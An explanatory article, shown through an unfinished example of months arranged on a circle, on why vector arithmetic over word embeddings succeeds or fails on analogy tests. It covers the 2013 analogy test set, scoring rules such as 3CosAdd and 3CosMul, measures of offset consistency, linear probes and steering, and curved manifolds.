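# Why vector arithmetic on learned embeddings fails when the representation space is curved

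## What is a word analogy test, and how does vector arithmetic answer it?

A word analogy test is a set of questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Researchers in natural language processing use these tests to examine word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a computer model uses to represent words. To answer the question with vector arithmetic, they subtract the numbers for *man* from those for *woman*, add the difference to the numbers for *king*, and look up the word whose numbers are closest to the result. With good embeddings, that word is *queen*. This is the best-known example in the field, and it is usually written king − man + woman ≈ queen.

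The difference between two embeddings is called an offset. Vector arithmetic assumes that the offset from *man* to *woman* also leads from *king* to *queen*, and from any other masculine word to its feminine counterpart. This can hold everywhere if the embeddings have a flat arrangement. If they lie along a curved surface, the offset for the same relation may point in different directions in different regions, and an offset taken from one region will then miss its target in another. It is still an open question how often this happens in real models, and how often the errors have a more ordinary cause.

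### Embeddings and closeness

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, image, place or other item. Word embeddings often have 300 numbers or more. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near which others in a large body of text, and adjusts each word's vector as the predictions improve. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, point out that *doctor* and *lawyer* can land close together even if they never occur in the same passage, because both occur near *work* and *job*.

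The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) gives the same result because its direction doesn't change.

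A nearest-neighbour search computes the cosine between one vector and the vector of every word in the vocabulary, then returns the word with the highest cosine. Kozlowski and colleagues describe a study that used nearest neighbours to track the word *gay* through the twentieth century. Its vector moved from near *cheerful* and *frolicsome* to near *lesbian* and *bisexual*.

### The parallelogram

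The arithmetic is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed it in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* as a theory of how people think. They treated concepts as points in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. In their model, A is to B as C is to D when A differs from B in the same direction and by the same amount as C differs from D. The ideal answer is therefore the point C + B − A, which forms a parallelogram with the other three. The closer an available answer is to that point, the more likely people are to choose it.

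Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair among 30 mammals and had fitted the ratings to three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. They drew animals at random to make 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep?", and asked 35 students to rank the answers. The students ranked the animal nearest the ideal point (the cow in this example) first 70.9% of the time, and the farthest animal first less than 5% of the time.

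The second experiment tested the geometry more directly. If only the ideal point matters, people should give the same answers to two unrelated problems that lead to the same point, such as "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" Over twelve such pairs the answers mostly agreed, though they differed somewhat more than chance would predict, largely because of a few comparisons. In a third experiment, students learned three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, purely from analogies. They then rated how much each one differed from real animals, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances between the real animals and the points the experimenters had in mind.

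This is good evidence for a small domain, but all the items were mammals and the space had only three dimensions. The first experiment also used only problems with an animal near the ideal point, so a decent answer always existed. Wider tests have had less favorable results. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) compared the model with more than 5,000 human judgments on ten kinds of relation and found that it fitted some kinds but not others. People also sometimes rated the similarity of two word pairs differently when the order of the pairs was reversed, which violates the symmetry required of any true distance.

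A 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that a simpler rule, picking a word similar to C, predicted the full range of people's completions better than the parallelogram did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six large language models and asked 390 people to rate the models' completions alongside the human ones. Raters preferred most of the models' completions by a small margin, at most 0.18 on a seven-point scale, and closer agreement with the parallelogram helped to predict the higher ratings. So the parallelogram may describe what people recognise as a good analogy better than what they come up with. Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe, a separately trained set of word embeddings, so the result describes the layout of words in GloVe and does not show how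 the language models reach their answers.

### The 2013 test set

In computing, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig noticed the parallelogram in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, a type of language model that reads text one word at a time. Nobody had built the model to solve analogies. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, then looked for ways to train such vectors with less computation, and wrote a large analogy test to measure their quality. Their most successful design, skip-gram, takes each word in a text and predicts the words around it.

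The test has 19,544 questions, of which its makers called 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic. They listed word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities and their states. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the number of questions in each category.

| Relation | Example | Questions |
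|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | |
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway | 506 |
| All capitals | Astana : Kazakhstan :: Harare : Zimbabwe | 4,524 |
| Currency | Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial | 866 |
| City in state | Chicago : Illinois :: Stockton : California | 2,467 |
| Man–woman | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter | 506 |
| **Syntactic** | | |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently :: rapid : rapidly | 992 |
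| Opposite | possibly : impossibly :: ethical : unethical | 812 |
| Comparative | great : greater :: tough : tougher | 1,332 |
| Superlative | easy : easiest :: lucky : luckiest | 1,122 |
| Present participle | think : thinking :: read : reading | 1,056 |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland : Swiss :: Cambodia : Cambodian | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking : walked :: swimming : swam | 1,560 |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice :: dollar : dollars | 1,332 |
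| Plural verbs | work : works :: speak : speaks | 870 |

About 85% of the semantic questions are about capitals or American cities, so a high semantic score mostly reflects accuracy on geography. The relation between *king* and *queen* is in one of the two smallest categories.

The first scores were modest by later standards. The older recurrent network's vectors answered 24.6% of the questions correctly. Skip-gram vectors of 300 numbers, trained on 783 million words, reached 53.3%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers, trained on six billion words, reached 65.6%. More text explains only part of the gain. When Mikolov and colleagues trained both designs on the same text with vectors of the same size, skip-gram scored 55% on the semantic questions, compared with 9% for the recurrent network.

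Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using the offset of one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. This would be expected if every pair shared a common direction plus some noise of its own, because averaging reduces noise. But the improvement doesn't prove that the pairs share a direction, since an average can also be a passable compromise between directions that differ.

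The second paper of that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), extended the method to phrases and reported 72% accuracy on questions such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?" (Toronto Maple Leafs). It also plotted countries and their capitals using principal components. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction in which they spread out most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first that covers most of the remaining spread. Plotting the 1,000-number vectors on these two axes showed how countries relate to capitals, although the training included no explicit information about what a capital is.

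### Scoring an answer

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the program forms the vector b − a + c, compares it with every word in the vocabulary by cosine, strikes out the three words of the question, and returns the best match that remains. The answer counts only if it is exactly the expected word; a synonym is an error. As a formula:

answer = the word d, other than a, b and c, that maximises cos(d, b − a + c)

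Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this rule 3CosAdd.

Suppose each word has just two numbers. The first is high for royal words and low for common ones, and the second is high for female words and low for male ones. Let *man* be (−3, −1), *woman* (−3, 0) and *king* (3, −1). The offset *woman* − *man* is (0, 1), and adding it to *king* gives (3, 0).

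| Word | Vector | Cosine with (3, 0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (3, −1) | 0.95 | struck out |
| queen | (3, 2) | 0.83 | returned as the answer |
| prince | (2, −2) | 0.71 | |
| aunt | (−2, 2) | −0.71 | |
| man | (−3, −1) | −0.95 | struck out |
| woman | (−3, 0) | −1.00 | struck out |

The answer is right, but the sum fell well short of *queen*. The true offset from *king* to *queen* is (0, 3), three times as long as the one from *man* to *woman*. The search still returned *queen* because no other permitted word was closer to the sum. Without the strike-out rule, the program would have returned *king*, and Linzen found that this nearly always happens with real embeddings.

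Levy and Goldberg showed what the rule rewards. If every word vector has length 1, the cosine between d and b − a + c is (d · b − d · a + d · c) divided by the length of b − a + c. That length is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking, and each product of two unit vectors is simply their cosine. 3CosAdd therefore picks the word with the highest value of

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

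In other words, it picks a word that resembles b and c and does not resemble a. This form doesn't involve a direction, and one large term can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", using count-based vectors, in which each entry records how strongly a word is associated with one particular neighbouring word. *Iraq* scores 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. *Mosul*, another Iraqi city, scores higher, at 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244, because its similarity to *Baghdad* outweighs the fact that it isn't a country. Word2vec embeddings give the same wrong answer.

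Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts:

cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Embedding cosines can be negative, so each is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplication gives more weight to proportional differences between small similarities, and *Iraq* now scores higher than *Mosul*, 0.259 to 0.236. On the 2013 test set, 3CosMul raised the accuracy of word2vec embeddings from 62.7% to 66.7%. Count-based vectors improved from 45% to 68%, which suggests that the regularities were already in the word counts and that neural training preserved them.

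Levy and Goldberg also tested a rule that looks only at direction, choosing the d for which d − c points most nearly the same way as b − a. It answered 14.5% of the questions correctly. Given *man*, *woman* and *king*, they explain, such a rule is likely to find something feminine but not necessarily something royal. On a different test, which supplies a short list of related candidates, the same rule did better than 3CosAdd, 44.8% against 38.5%. Direction therefore carries some information, but in a search of the whole vocabulary most of the success depends on the answer also lying close to c.

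### From word offsets to directions in language models

The 2013 result was influential because it suggested that a relation or a property is a direction in the space. Researchers could use such a direction as a scale. Kozlowski and colleagues, for example, built a gender direction from differences such as man − woman and placed occupations along it. *Nurse* and *nanny* fell towards one end, and *engineer* and *lawyer* towards the other.

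Researchers then applied the same picture to language models. Word2vec gives each word a single vector, but a modern language model computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. The word *bank* therefore has different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. To test whether hidden states carry some property, researchers train a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and predicts the property from the sum. These weights form a direction in the vector space. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics.

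A probe's success can depend on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on the model's hidden states classified discs as black or white with 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

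Researchers also use directions to steer models, which means changing their behaviour by altering their hidden states. They usually do this by adding a fixed vector, much as 3CosAdd adds an offset to *king*. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's output turned towards the bridge. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) bases the case for such methods on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) treats the word-vector analogies as the first evidence for this hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of the work they reviewed assumed the hypothesis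 without testing it, to justify probes, steering vectors and other linear tools.

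## How much of the success on word analogies came from consistent directions?

Much of the early support for the linear representation hypothesis came from word analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to d". But a correct answer does not prove that the offset from c to d matches the offset from a to b. If d is already the nearest neighbour of c, adding an offset in the wrong direction to c can still return d.

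### Right answers without the offset

Linzen measured how often that happens on the 2013 test set, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. Linzen answered every question with 3CosAdd and then with simpler or altered rules.

| Rule | The answer is the word nearest to | Words struck out |
|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | c + b − a | a, b, c |
| Literal method | c + b − a | none |
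| Ignore a | c + b | a, b, c |
| Only c | c | a, b, c |
| Opposite offset | c − (b − a) | a, b, c |

The method almost never worked when the program could return any word. It returned c for 93% of the questions and b for another 5%, leaving 2% for the rest of the vocabulary. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also rule out the three words in the question, but the program needs this rule because the sum usually lands nearer to c than to the right answer. That weakens the case for a consistent offset.

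For plural nouns, returning the nearest neighbour of c gave the right answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, was still right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that *banana* and *bananas* are close together. Superlatives are better evidence for an offset, because the simpler rules did poorly on them.

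3CosAdd beat the simpler rules in every category, so the offset contributes something, but how much depends on the embeddings. Linzen compared three sets that differed in their context window, the number of neighbouring words that skip-gram uses on each side. The set with a two-word window gave the strongest evidence of consistent offsets, even though it had the lowest score: 3CosAdd answered 53% of the questions correctly, 42 percentage points more than the only-c rule. With a window of ten words, 3CosAdd answered 58% correctly, but its lead over only-c shrank to 33 points.

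Linzen also reversed the questions. "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?", with *Stockton* as the answer. Reversal doesn't change how well the offsets agree. The sum differs from *California* by the vector c + b − a − d in the original question, and from *Stockton* by the same vector with its sign changed in the reversed one, so the distance to the answer is the same. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% on American cities and from 90% to 53% on common capitals. Across the relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the only-c rule's accuracy, which suggests that much of the fall came from the words surrounding the target.

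### Relations that fail on a broader test

The 2013 set covers only 14 relations. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and nearly 100,000 questions. The relations are evenly divided into four types: inflectional (grammatical forms of one word), derivational (a new word built with a prefix or suffix), encyclopedic (facts about the world) and lexicographic (relations of meaning, such as synonyms and opposites).

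GloVe answered 80.4% of the 2013 questions correctly but only 28.5% of the BATS questions. A count-based model scored lower overall, with much the same pattern of easy and hard relations. Some of its results with a three-word context window were as follows.

| Type | Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Inflectional | Comparative | strong : stronger | 61% |
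| Derivational | re- + verb | create : recreate | 24% |
| Derivational | noun + -less | life : lifeless | 0% |
| Encyclopedic | Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Encyclopedic | Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Encyclopedic | Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |
| Lexicographic | Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Lexicographic | Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Lexicographic | Part and whole | car : engine | 3% |

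Capitals, which supply so many of the 2013 questions, are the easiest relation here. The relation between *king* and *queen* reaches only 25%.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, sorted the BATS questions by the distances between the words to find what the easy relations have in common. Accuracy generally fell as the distance between c and the answer, d, grew. GloVe answered 59% of the inflectional questions, 26% of the encyclopedic ones and 8% of the derivational ones. Two forms of a verb occur in similar contexts, while a derivational pair such as *govern* and *government* are different parts of speech and probably lie further apart.

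The distance from c to d can't explain every error. Rogers and colleagues kept *marry* and *remarry* as c and d, and changed only the example pair. Only one of the ten pairs, *apply* and *reapply*, returned *remarry*. *Acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, *engage* and *reengage* gave *eloped*, and the other six gave *marries* or *marrying*. Since the distance from *marry* to *remarry* was fixed, the example pairs' offsets must have differed. The margins were often tiny. With *invest* and *reinvest*, *marries* scored 0.59 and *remarry* 0.57.

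Cleaner text might reduce such differences, but Rogers and colleagues doubt that it would remove them. The prefix *re-* adds roughly the same meaning to each verb, but it doesn't necessarily change the words around each verb by the same amount. Words with several meanings add further differences. The vector for *queen*, for example, partly reflects the rock band.

The strike-out rule also causes errors. The answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*, which the program cannot return because the word appears in the question. Rogers and colleagues found this problem in several encyclopedic relations, including those between things and their colours and between countries and their languages.

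They also tested LRCos, a method that doesn't use an offset. It trains a classifier to recognize the kind of word that would be a correct answer, such as words for women, and then looks for a word of that kind close to c. LRCos was considerably more accurate than 3CosAdd, and its accuracy didn't drop when the input words were allowed as answers. An embedding can therefore contain the information needed for an analogy even when no single offset retrieves it. However, the accuracy of LRCos also falls with distance, and the method works only if the answers form a coherent class, which the synonyms of unrelated words do not.

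### Do good analogies form parallelograms?

Half of BATS tests word forms. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, consider such questions a poor guide to human reasoning. Anyone who sees *try* and *trying* can turn the made-up verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what *zoop* means. Questions about meaning are a harder test of the parallelogram.

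In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected about 30 human answers to each of roughly 850 problems, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" They ranked every word in the vocabulary by its closeness to b − a + c, and again by its closeness to c alone, as in Linzen's only-c rule. When a human answer ranked differently on the two lists, it ranked higher by closeness to c 57% of the time with GloVe and 54% with word2vec. Closeness to b − a + c did slightly better on the most common answer to each problem, but the difference was not statistically significant.

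People in a hurry may settle for any related word. To reduce that problem, Peterson and colleagues recruited 823 people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the offsets predicted the ratings best for pairs such as *farmer* and *tractor*, or *conductor* and *baton*. It did not predict them at all for synonyms, opposites, or pairs in which one word names a quality that the other lacks, such as *harmony* and *discordant*.

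Some of the judgments conflict with any model based on distance. By the triangle inequality, if x is close to y and y is close to z, then x can't be very far from z. But *nurse* and *patient* make a good analogy with *mother* and *baby*, and *mother* and *baby* make a good analogy with *frog* and *tadpole*, while *nurse* and *patient* don't match *frog* and *tadpole* at all. Peterson and colleagues tested 12 such sets and found significant violations in nine. Swapping the order of two word pairs also changed the ratings significantly in 75 of 500 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25.

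A curved space wouldn't solve this problem, because distances along a curved surface are also symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. A more likely explanation is that the words in a pair can be related in several ways, and people choose the relation that the other pair brings to mind.

Liu and colleagues found that language models did slightly better than people on the same problems because people gave many uncommon, weak answers. On average, the most frequent answer to a problem accounted for 85% of the models' responses but only 64% of people's. In a comparison of only the most frequent answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. A closer fit to the parallelogram still predicted higher ratings in this comparison, while greater similarity to c predicted lower ones.

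They then trained a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors to make the parallelograms more exact, using 123,454 analogies built from 4,422 word pairs. They left out pairs that appeared in the answers under study. The word the parallelogram rule ranked first now matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. Ranking words by closeness to c still gave the better average rank, though a small number of very bad misses dominates that average. The correlation between the parallelogram rule's predictions and the human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, but the rule still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

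Liu and colleagues also measured parallelograms in the hidden states of four of the six models, and found little sign that the models solve analogies by vector arithmetic. In GloVe, an increase of one standard deviation in parallelogram fit was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in the ratings. In the hidden states for single words, the figure was 0.09 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.03 and 0.04 for the other three models. Parallelograms in those hidden states therefore only weakly predict what people consider a good analogy, but this doesn't show that the hidden states are curved or that they lack parallelograms.

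### How parallel are the offsets?

Accuracy and human ratings are both indirect evidence about offsets. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the agreement directly, and also worked out why accuracy is such a poor substitute. Let o₁ be the offset b − a, and o₂ the offset d − c. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(c + o₁) · d = c · d + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · c

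The term c · d is large when c and d are similar, and o₁ · o₂ is large when the offsets agree. The term o₁ · c is the same for every candidate. In the earlier example with two numbers per word, the terms for *queen* are 7, 3 and −1, so similarity to *king* contributes more than twice as much as the agreement of the offsets. Fournier and colleagues found a similar imbalance in word2vec. On BATS, o₁ · o₂ was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than c · d, the largest term.

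The same algebra explains why the literal method returns c. If all word vectors have length 1, d scores higher than c only when

o₁ · o₂ > 1 − cos(c, d)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o₂. If the two offsets are equally long, d is therefore closer than c to the predicted point only when the angle between the offsets is less than 60° (a cosine above 0.5). Rogers and colleagues had suggested that the offset is usually too small to move c to a different word. Fournier and colleagues found instead that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding an offset moves c far, but into a region with no words nearby, so c is still the closest word.

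Their first direct measure, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. It is 1 if all the offsets point in the same direction and about 0 if they point in random directions. However, the score can be positive even when the embeddings don't encode which words belong together. If countries occupy one region and capitals another, the offset from *France* to *Beijing* points roughly the same way as the offset from *China* to *Paris*.

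The pairing consistency score deals with this by shuffling the pairs. It is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets, chosen at random, is higher than a cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Fournier and colleagues obtained these values for word2vec:

| Relations | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
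|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The inflectional offsets clearly agree more than chance would predict, but a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73°, which is closer to a right angle than to parallel. Averaging can still extract a useful direction. If the offsets' average cosine is 0.295, the mean of ten of them will have a cosine of about 0.49 with a new offset from the same relation. This helps explain why Mikolov and colleagues gained accuracy by averaging ten example pairs.

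Encyclopedic offsets have a higher average cosine than derivational ones, but nearly all of that cosine remains after shuffling. Most of their apparent agreement therefore comes from the two kinds of word in each relation occupying separate regions. The encyclopedic group includes ten relations, so one of them, such as capitals, may do better than the average.

Fournier and colleagues repeated the measurements on five other sets of embeddings, including GloVe and the input vectors of the language models BERT and GPT-2. Across all six sets, pairing consistency ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 for inflection, from 0.63 to 0.81 for derivation and from 0.51 to 0.67 for encyclopedic (factual) relations. It never exceeded 0.55 for lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and opposites. The evidence for shared offsets is therefore good for inflection, moderate for derivation, weak for most encyclopedic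 relations and close to absent for lexicographic ones.

The embeddings rank differently by accuracy than by pairing consistency. Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency in all four groups, but on the standard test it answered only 36% of the inflectional questions correctly, compared with 69% for word2vec.

A theory that explains high accuracy may therefore fail to explain the offsets. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, examined one such theory, by Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales, according to which the arithmetic works when the pair *king* and *woman* occurs in the same surroundings as the pair *man* and *queen*. In a sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the word combinations that the theory needs for BATS ever occurred within the same five-word window. For those that did, millions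 of other combinations typically had more similar surroundings than the one the theory requires. Embeddings trained on the same text still solved analogies about as well as expected.

Some relations cannot have a shared offset, even in a perfectly flat space. Synonymy holds in both directions, so the offset from *sofa* to *couch* would have to equal the offset from *couch* to *sofa*, which is possible only if the offset is zero. The same is true of opposites, so the 33% accuracy on pairs such as *up* and *down* probably reflects how close the words are. A shared offset also fails when several items have the same answer. If one offset led from every country to its language, *Bolivia* and *Peru* would need identical vectors because both lead to *Spanish*. Likewise, if one offset led from every American city to its state, cities in the same state would need identical vectors.

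The partial agreement among inflectional offsets is harder to interpret because noise, multiple meanings and curvature could each turn the offsets away from a common direction. On a smoothly curved surface, offsets in neighbouring regions should agree more than offsets in distant ones, but an average over all the pairs in a relation can't show whether they do.

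## What does the arithmetic assume, and what goes wrong on a curved surface?

Curvature rotates each offset by an amount that depends on where the pair lies, while noise rotates it at random. The effect of curvature is easiest to see on simple shapes with no noise in the positions.

### The assumption as an equation

Vector arithmetic assumes that for any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) in a relation,

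b − a = d − c

The offsets must agree in both direction and length. Real embeddings never satisfy the equation exactly, but the search for the nearest item can still find the right one when the errors are small. With straight-line distance, the search always returns d if the distance from c + b − a to d is less than half the distance from d to the nearest other item.

Rearranging the equation gives c − a = d − b. So if man is to woman as king is to queen, then man is to king as woman is to queen. *A Generalized Parallelogram Rule for Proportional Analogies on Riemannian Manifolds* (Murena and Hartmann, 2026) lists this exchange of the middle terms among the properties that define a proportional analogy. Vector addition guarantees this property because c + b − a and b + c − a are the same vector.

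### Three meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis covers more than this equation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers use "linear" in three senses.

| Sense | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The offsets of all pairs lie along one direction | woman − man is parallel to queen − king |
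| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | A weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers predicts whether the output will be French |
| Intervention | Adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves others alone | The output switches from English to French |

The first sense leads to the second by a short calculation. A language model condenses the text so far into a final hidden state h, and it stores an output vector for every token it can produce. The dot product of h with a token's output vector is that token's score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The normalising term is the same for every token, so it drops out of a comparison between two of them:

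log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (queen − king)

If every masculine–feminine offset is a positive multiple of one vector v, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of h · v, so v is a linear probe for gender.

To control gender, we can add a vector u to h. This changes the log-odds by u · (queen − king), so u must have a positive dot product with v. To leave other concepts alone, u must also be at right angles to the offsets for everything that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalisation. A vector that meets both conditions is generally different from v.

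Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the output vectors of LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They used 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how closely the pair's own offset matched that direction. The offsets were much better aligned than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. When they added a gender vector to the hidden state for "Long live the", *queen* became the most likely next word and *king* dropped out of the top five.

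This supports a weaker claim than b − a = d − c. The definition lets the offsets differ in length, and the test measures only whether they agree more than random offsets do. Random pairs are also an easier comparison than the shuffled pairs Fournier and colleagues used.

### Readable but not steerable

A linear probe can work perfectly where the other two senses fail. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, illustrates this with a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring:

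position(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

The first coordinate is t itself, so a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) reads t without error. Increasing t by a quarter turn, about 1.571, requires an offset of (1.571, −1, 1) from t = 0, but (1.571, 1, −1) from half a turn further on. Using the first offset at the second starting point gives a result 2.83 from the correct point and well off the helix. The probe still reads the intended value because the first coordinate is right. Checking a steered state with the probe that supplied the concept can therefore miss the error.

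The same study found a less tidy case in MolmoBot, a model that guides a robot arm from camera images. One probe estimated the distance to the target object within 15 cm, and another estimated it from 15 to 70 cm. The two probe directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04. The model's hidden states therefore trace something like an L as the arm approaches, so the vector for "five centimetres closer" is different near the object than far from it. By contrast, the positions of the gripper and the target in the same model each occupied a three-dimensional subspace in which straight paths stayed nearly straight.

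The effect of steering along a probe direction also depends on the coordinates of the hidden states. Park and colleagues point out that training does not settle these coordinates, because an invertible linear change to them, with a matching change to the output vectors, leaves every prediction the same. Suppose the first number in every hidden state doubles. A probe with weights (1, 1) must then become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Adding the old probe before doubling makes the doubled number 2 higher, but adding the new probe after doubling makes it only 0.5 higher. Two models with identical outputs therefore respond differently when each is steered along its own probe direction.

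Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch, because a probe is a function that acts on hidden states and the recipe treats it as a hidden state. The mismatch disappears only if the geometry is Euclidean, which they see little reason to expect. When they added a probe vector to steer the language model Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verb forms, some probability went to unrelated tokens such as *to*. Their geometry measures the distance between hidden states by how much the model's outputs differ, so this result does not show that the hidden states lie along a curved surface.

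The equation b − a = d − c is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Equal offsets remain equal after any linear change of coordinates, although cosines and lengths may change. An exact match is therefore a property of the model, but how close two unequal offsets are depends partly on the coordinates.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. Both versions allow for a few curved concepts, but vector arithmetic would still fail on those.

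### Manifolds and two kinds of curvature

The vector space that holds the embeddings is always flat, but the embeddings may lie on or near a curved manifold. A manifold is a smooth curve, a surface, or their equivalent in higher dimensions, and a small enough piece of it looks flat. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best matches the manifold near that point. For a circle it is the tangent line, and for a sphere it is the plane that touches the sphere there.

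A manifold has extrinsic curvature if it bends within the surrounding space, so that its tangent spaces change direction from point to point. It has intrinsic curvature if you could detect the curvature by measuring only within the manifold. A rolled-up sheet of paper has extrinsic but not intrinsic curvature, because rolling doesn't stretch the paper. A triangle drawn on it keeps its side lengths, and its angles still add up to 180°. A sphere has both kinds of curvature. A triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270°.

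A geodesic is the straightest path that stays on the manifold. On a sphere, the geodesics are great circles, such as the equator and the meridians. *Gromov-Hausdorff versus Hausdorff distances for Euclidean submanifolds with positive reach* (2026) calls the straight-line distance between two points through the surrounding space extrinsic, and the length of the shortest path between them within the manifold intrinsic.

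Mathematicians compare directions at different points using parallel transport, which carries a tangent vector along a path without turning it within the manifold. Murena, Cornuéjols and Dessalles (2018), in *Opening the Parallelogram*, illustrate this with a person who walks along the equator with their nose always pointing towards the North Pole. In flat space, parallel transport leaves a vector's components unchanged, so vector arithmetic can ignore it.

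### Twelve months on a circle

The months of the year illustrate the effect of extrinsic curvature alone. Models tend to arrange cyclic concepts like these in rings because embeddings inherit symmetries from the training data. This example uses an idealised circle of radius 1, with January at 0° and each later month another 30° round. January is therefore at (1, 0), February at (0.866, 0.5) and July at (−1, 0).

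The question is "January is to February as July is to what?" The offset from January to February is (−0.134, 0.5), and adding it to July gives (−1.134, 0.5).

| Month | Position | Distance from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| June | (−0.866, 0.5) | 0.27 |
| July | (−1, 0) | 0.52 |
| May | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0.73 |
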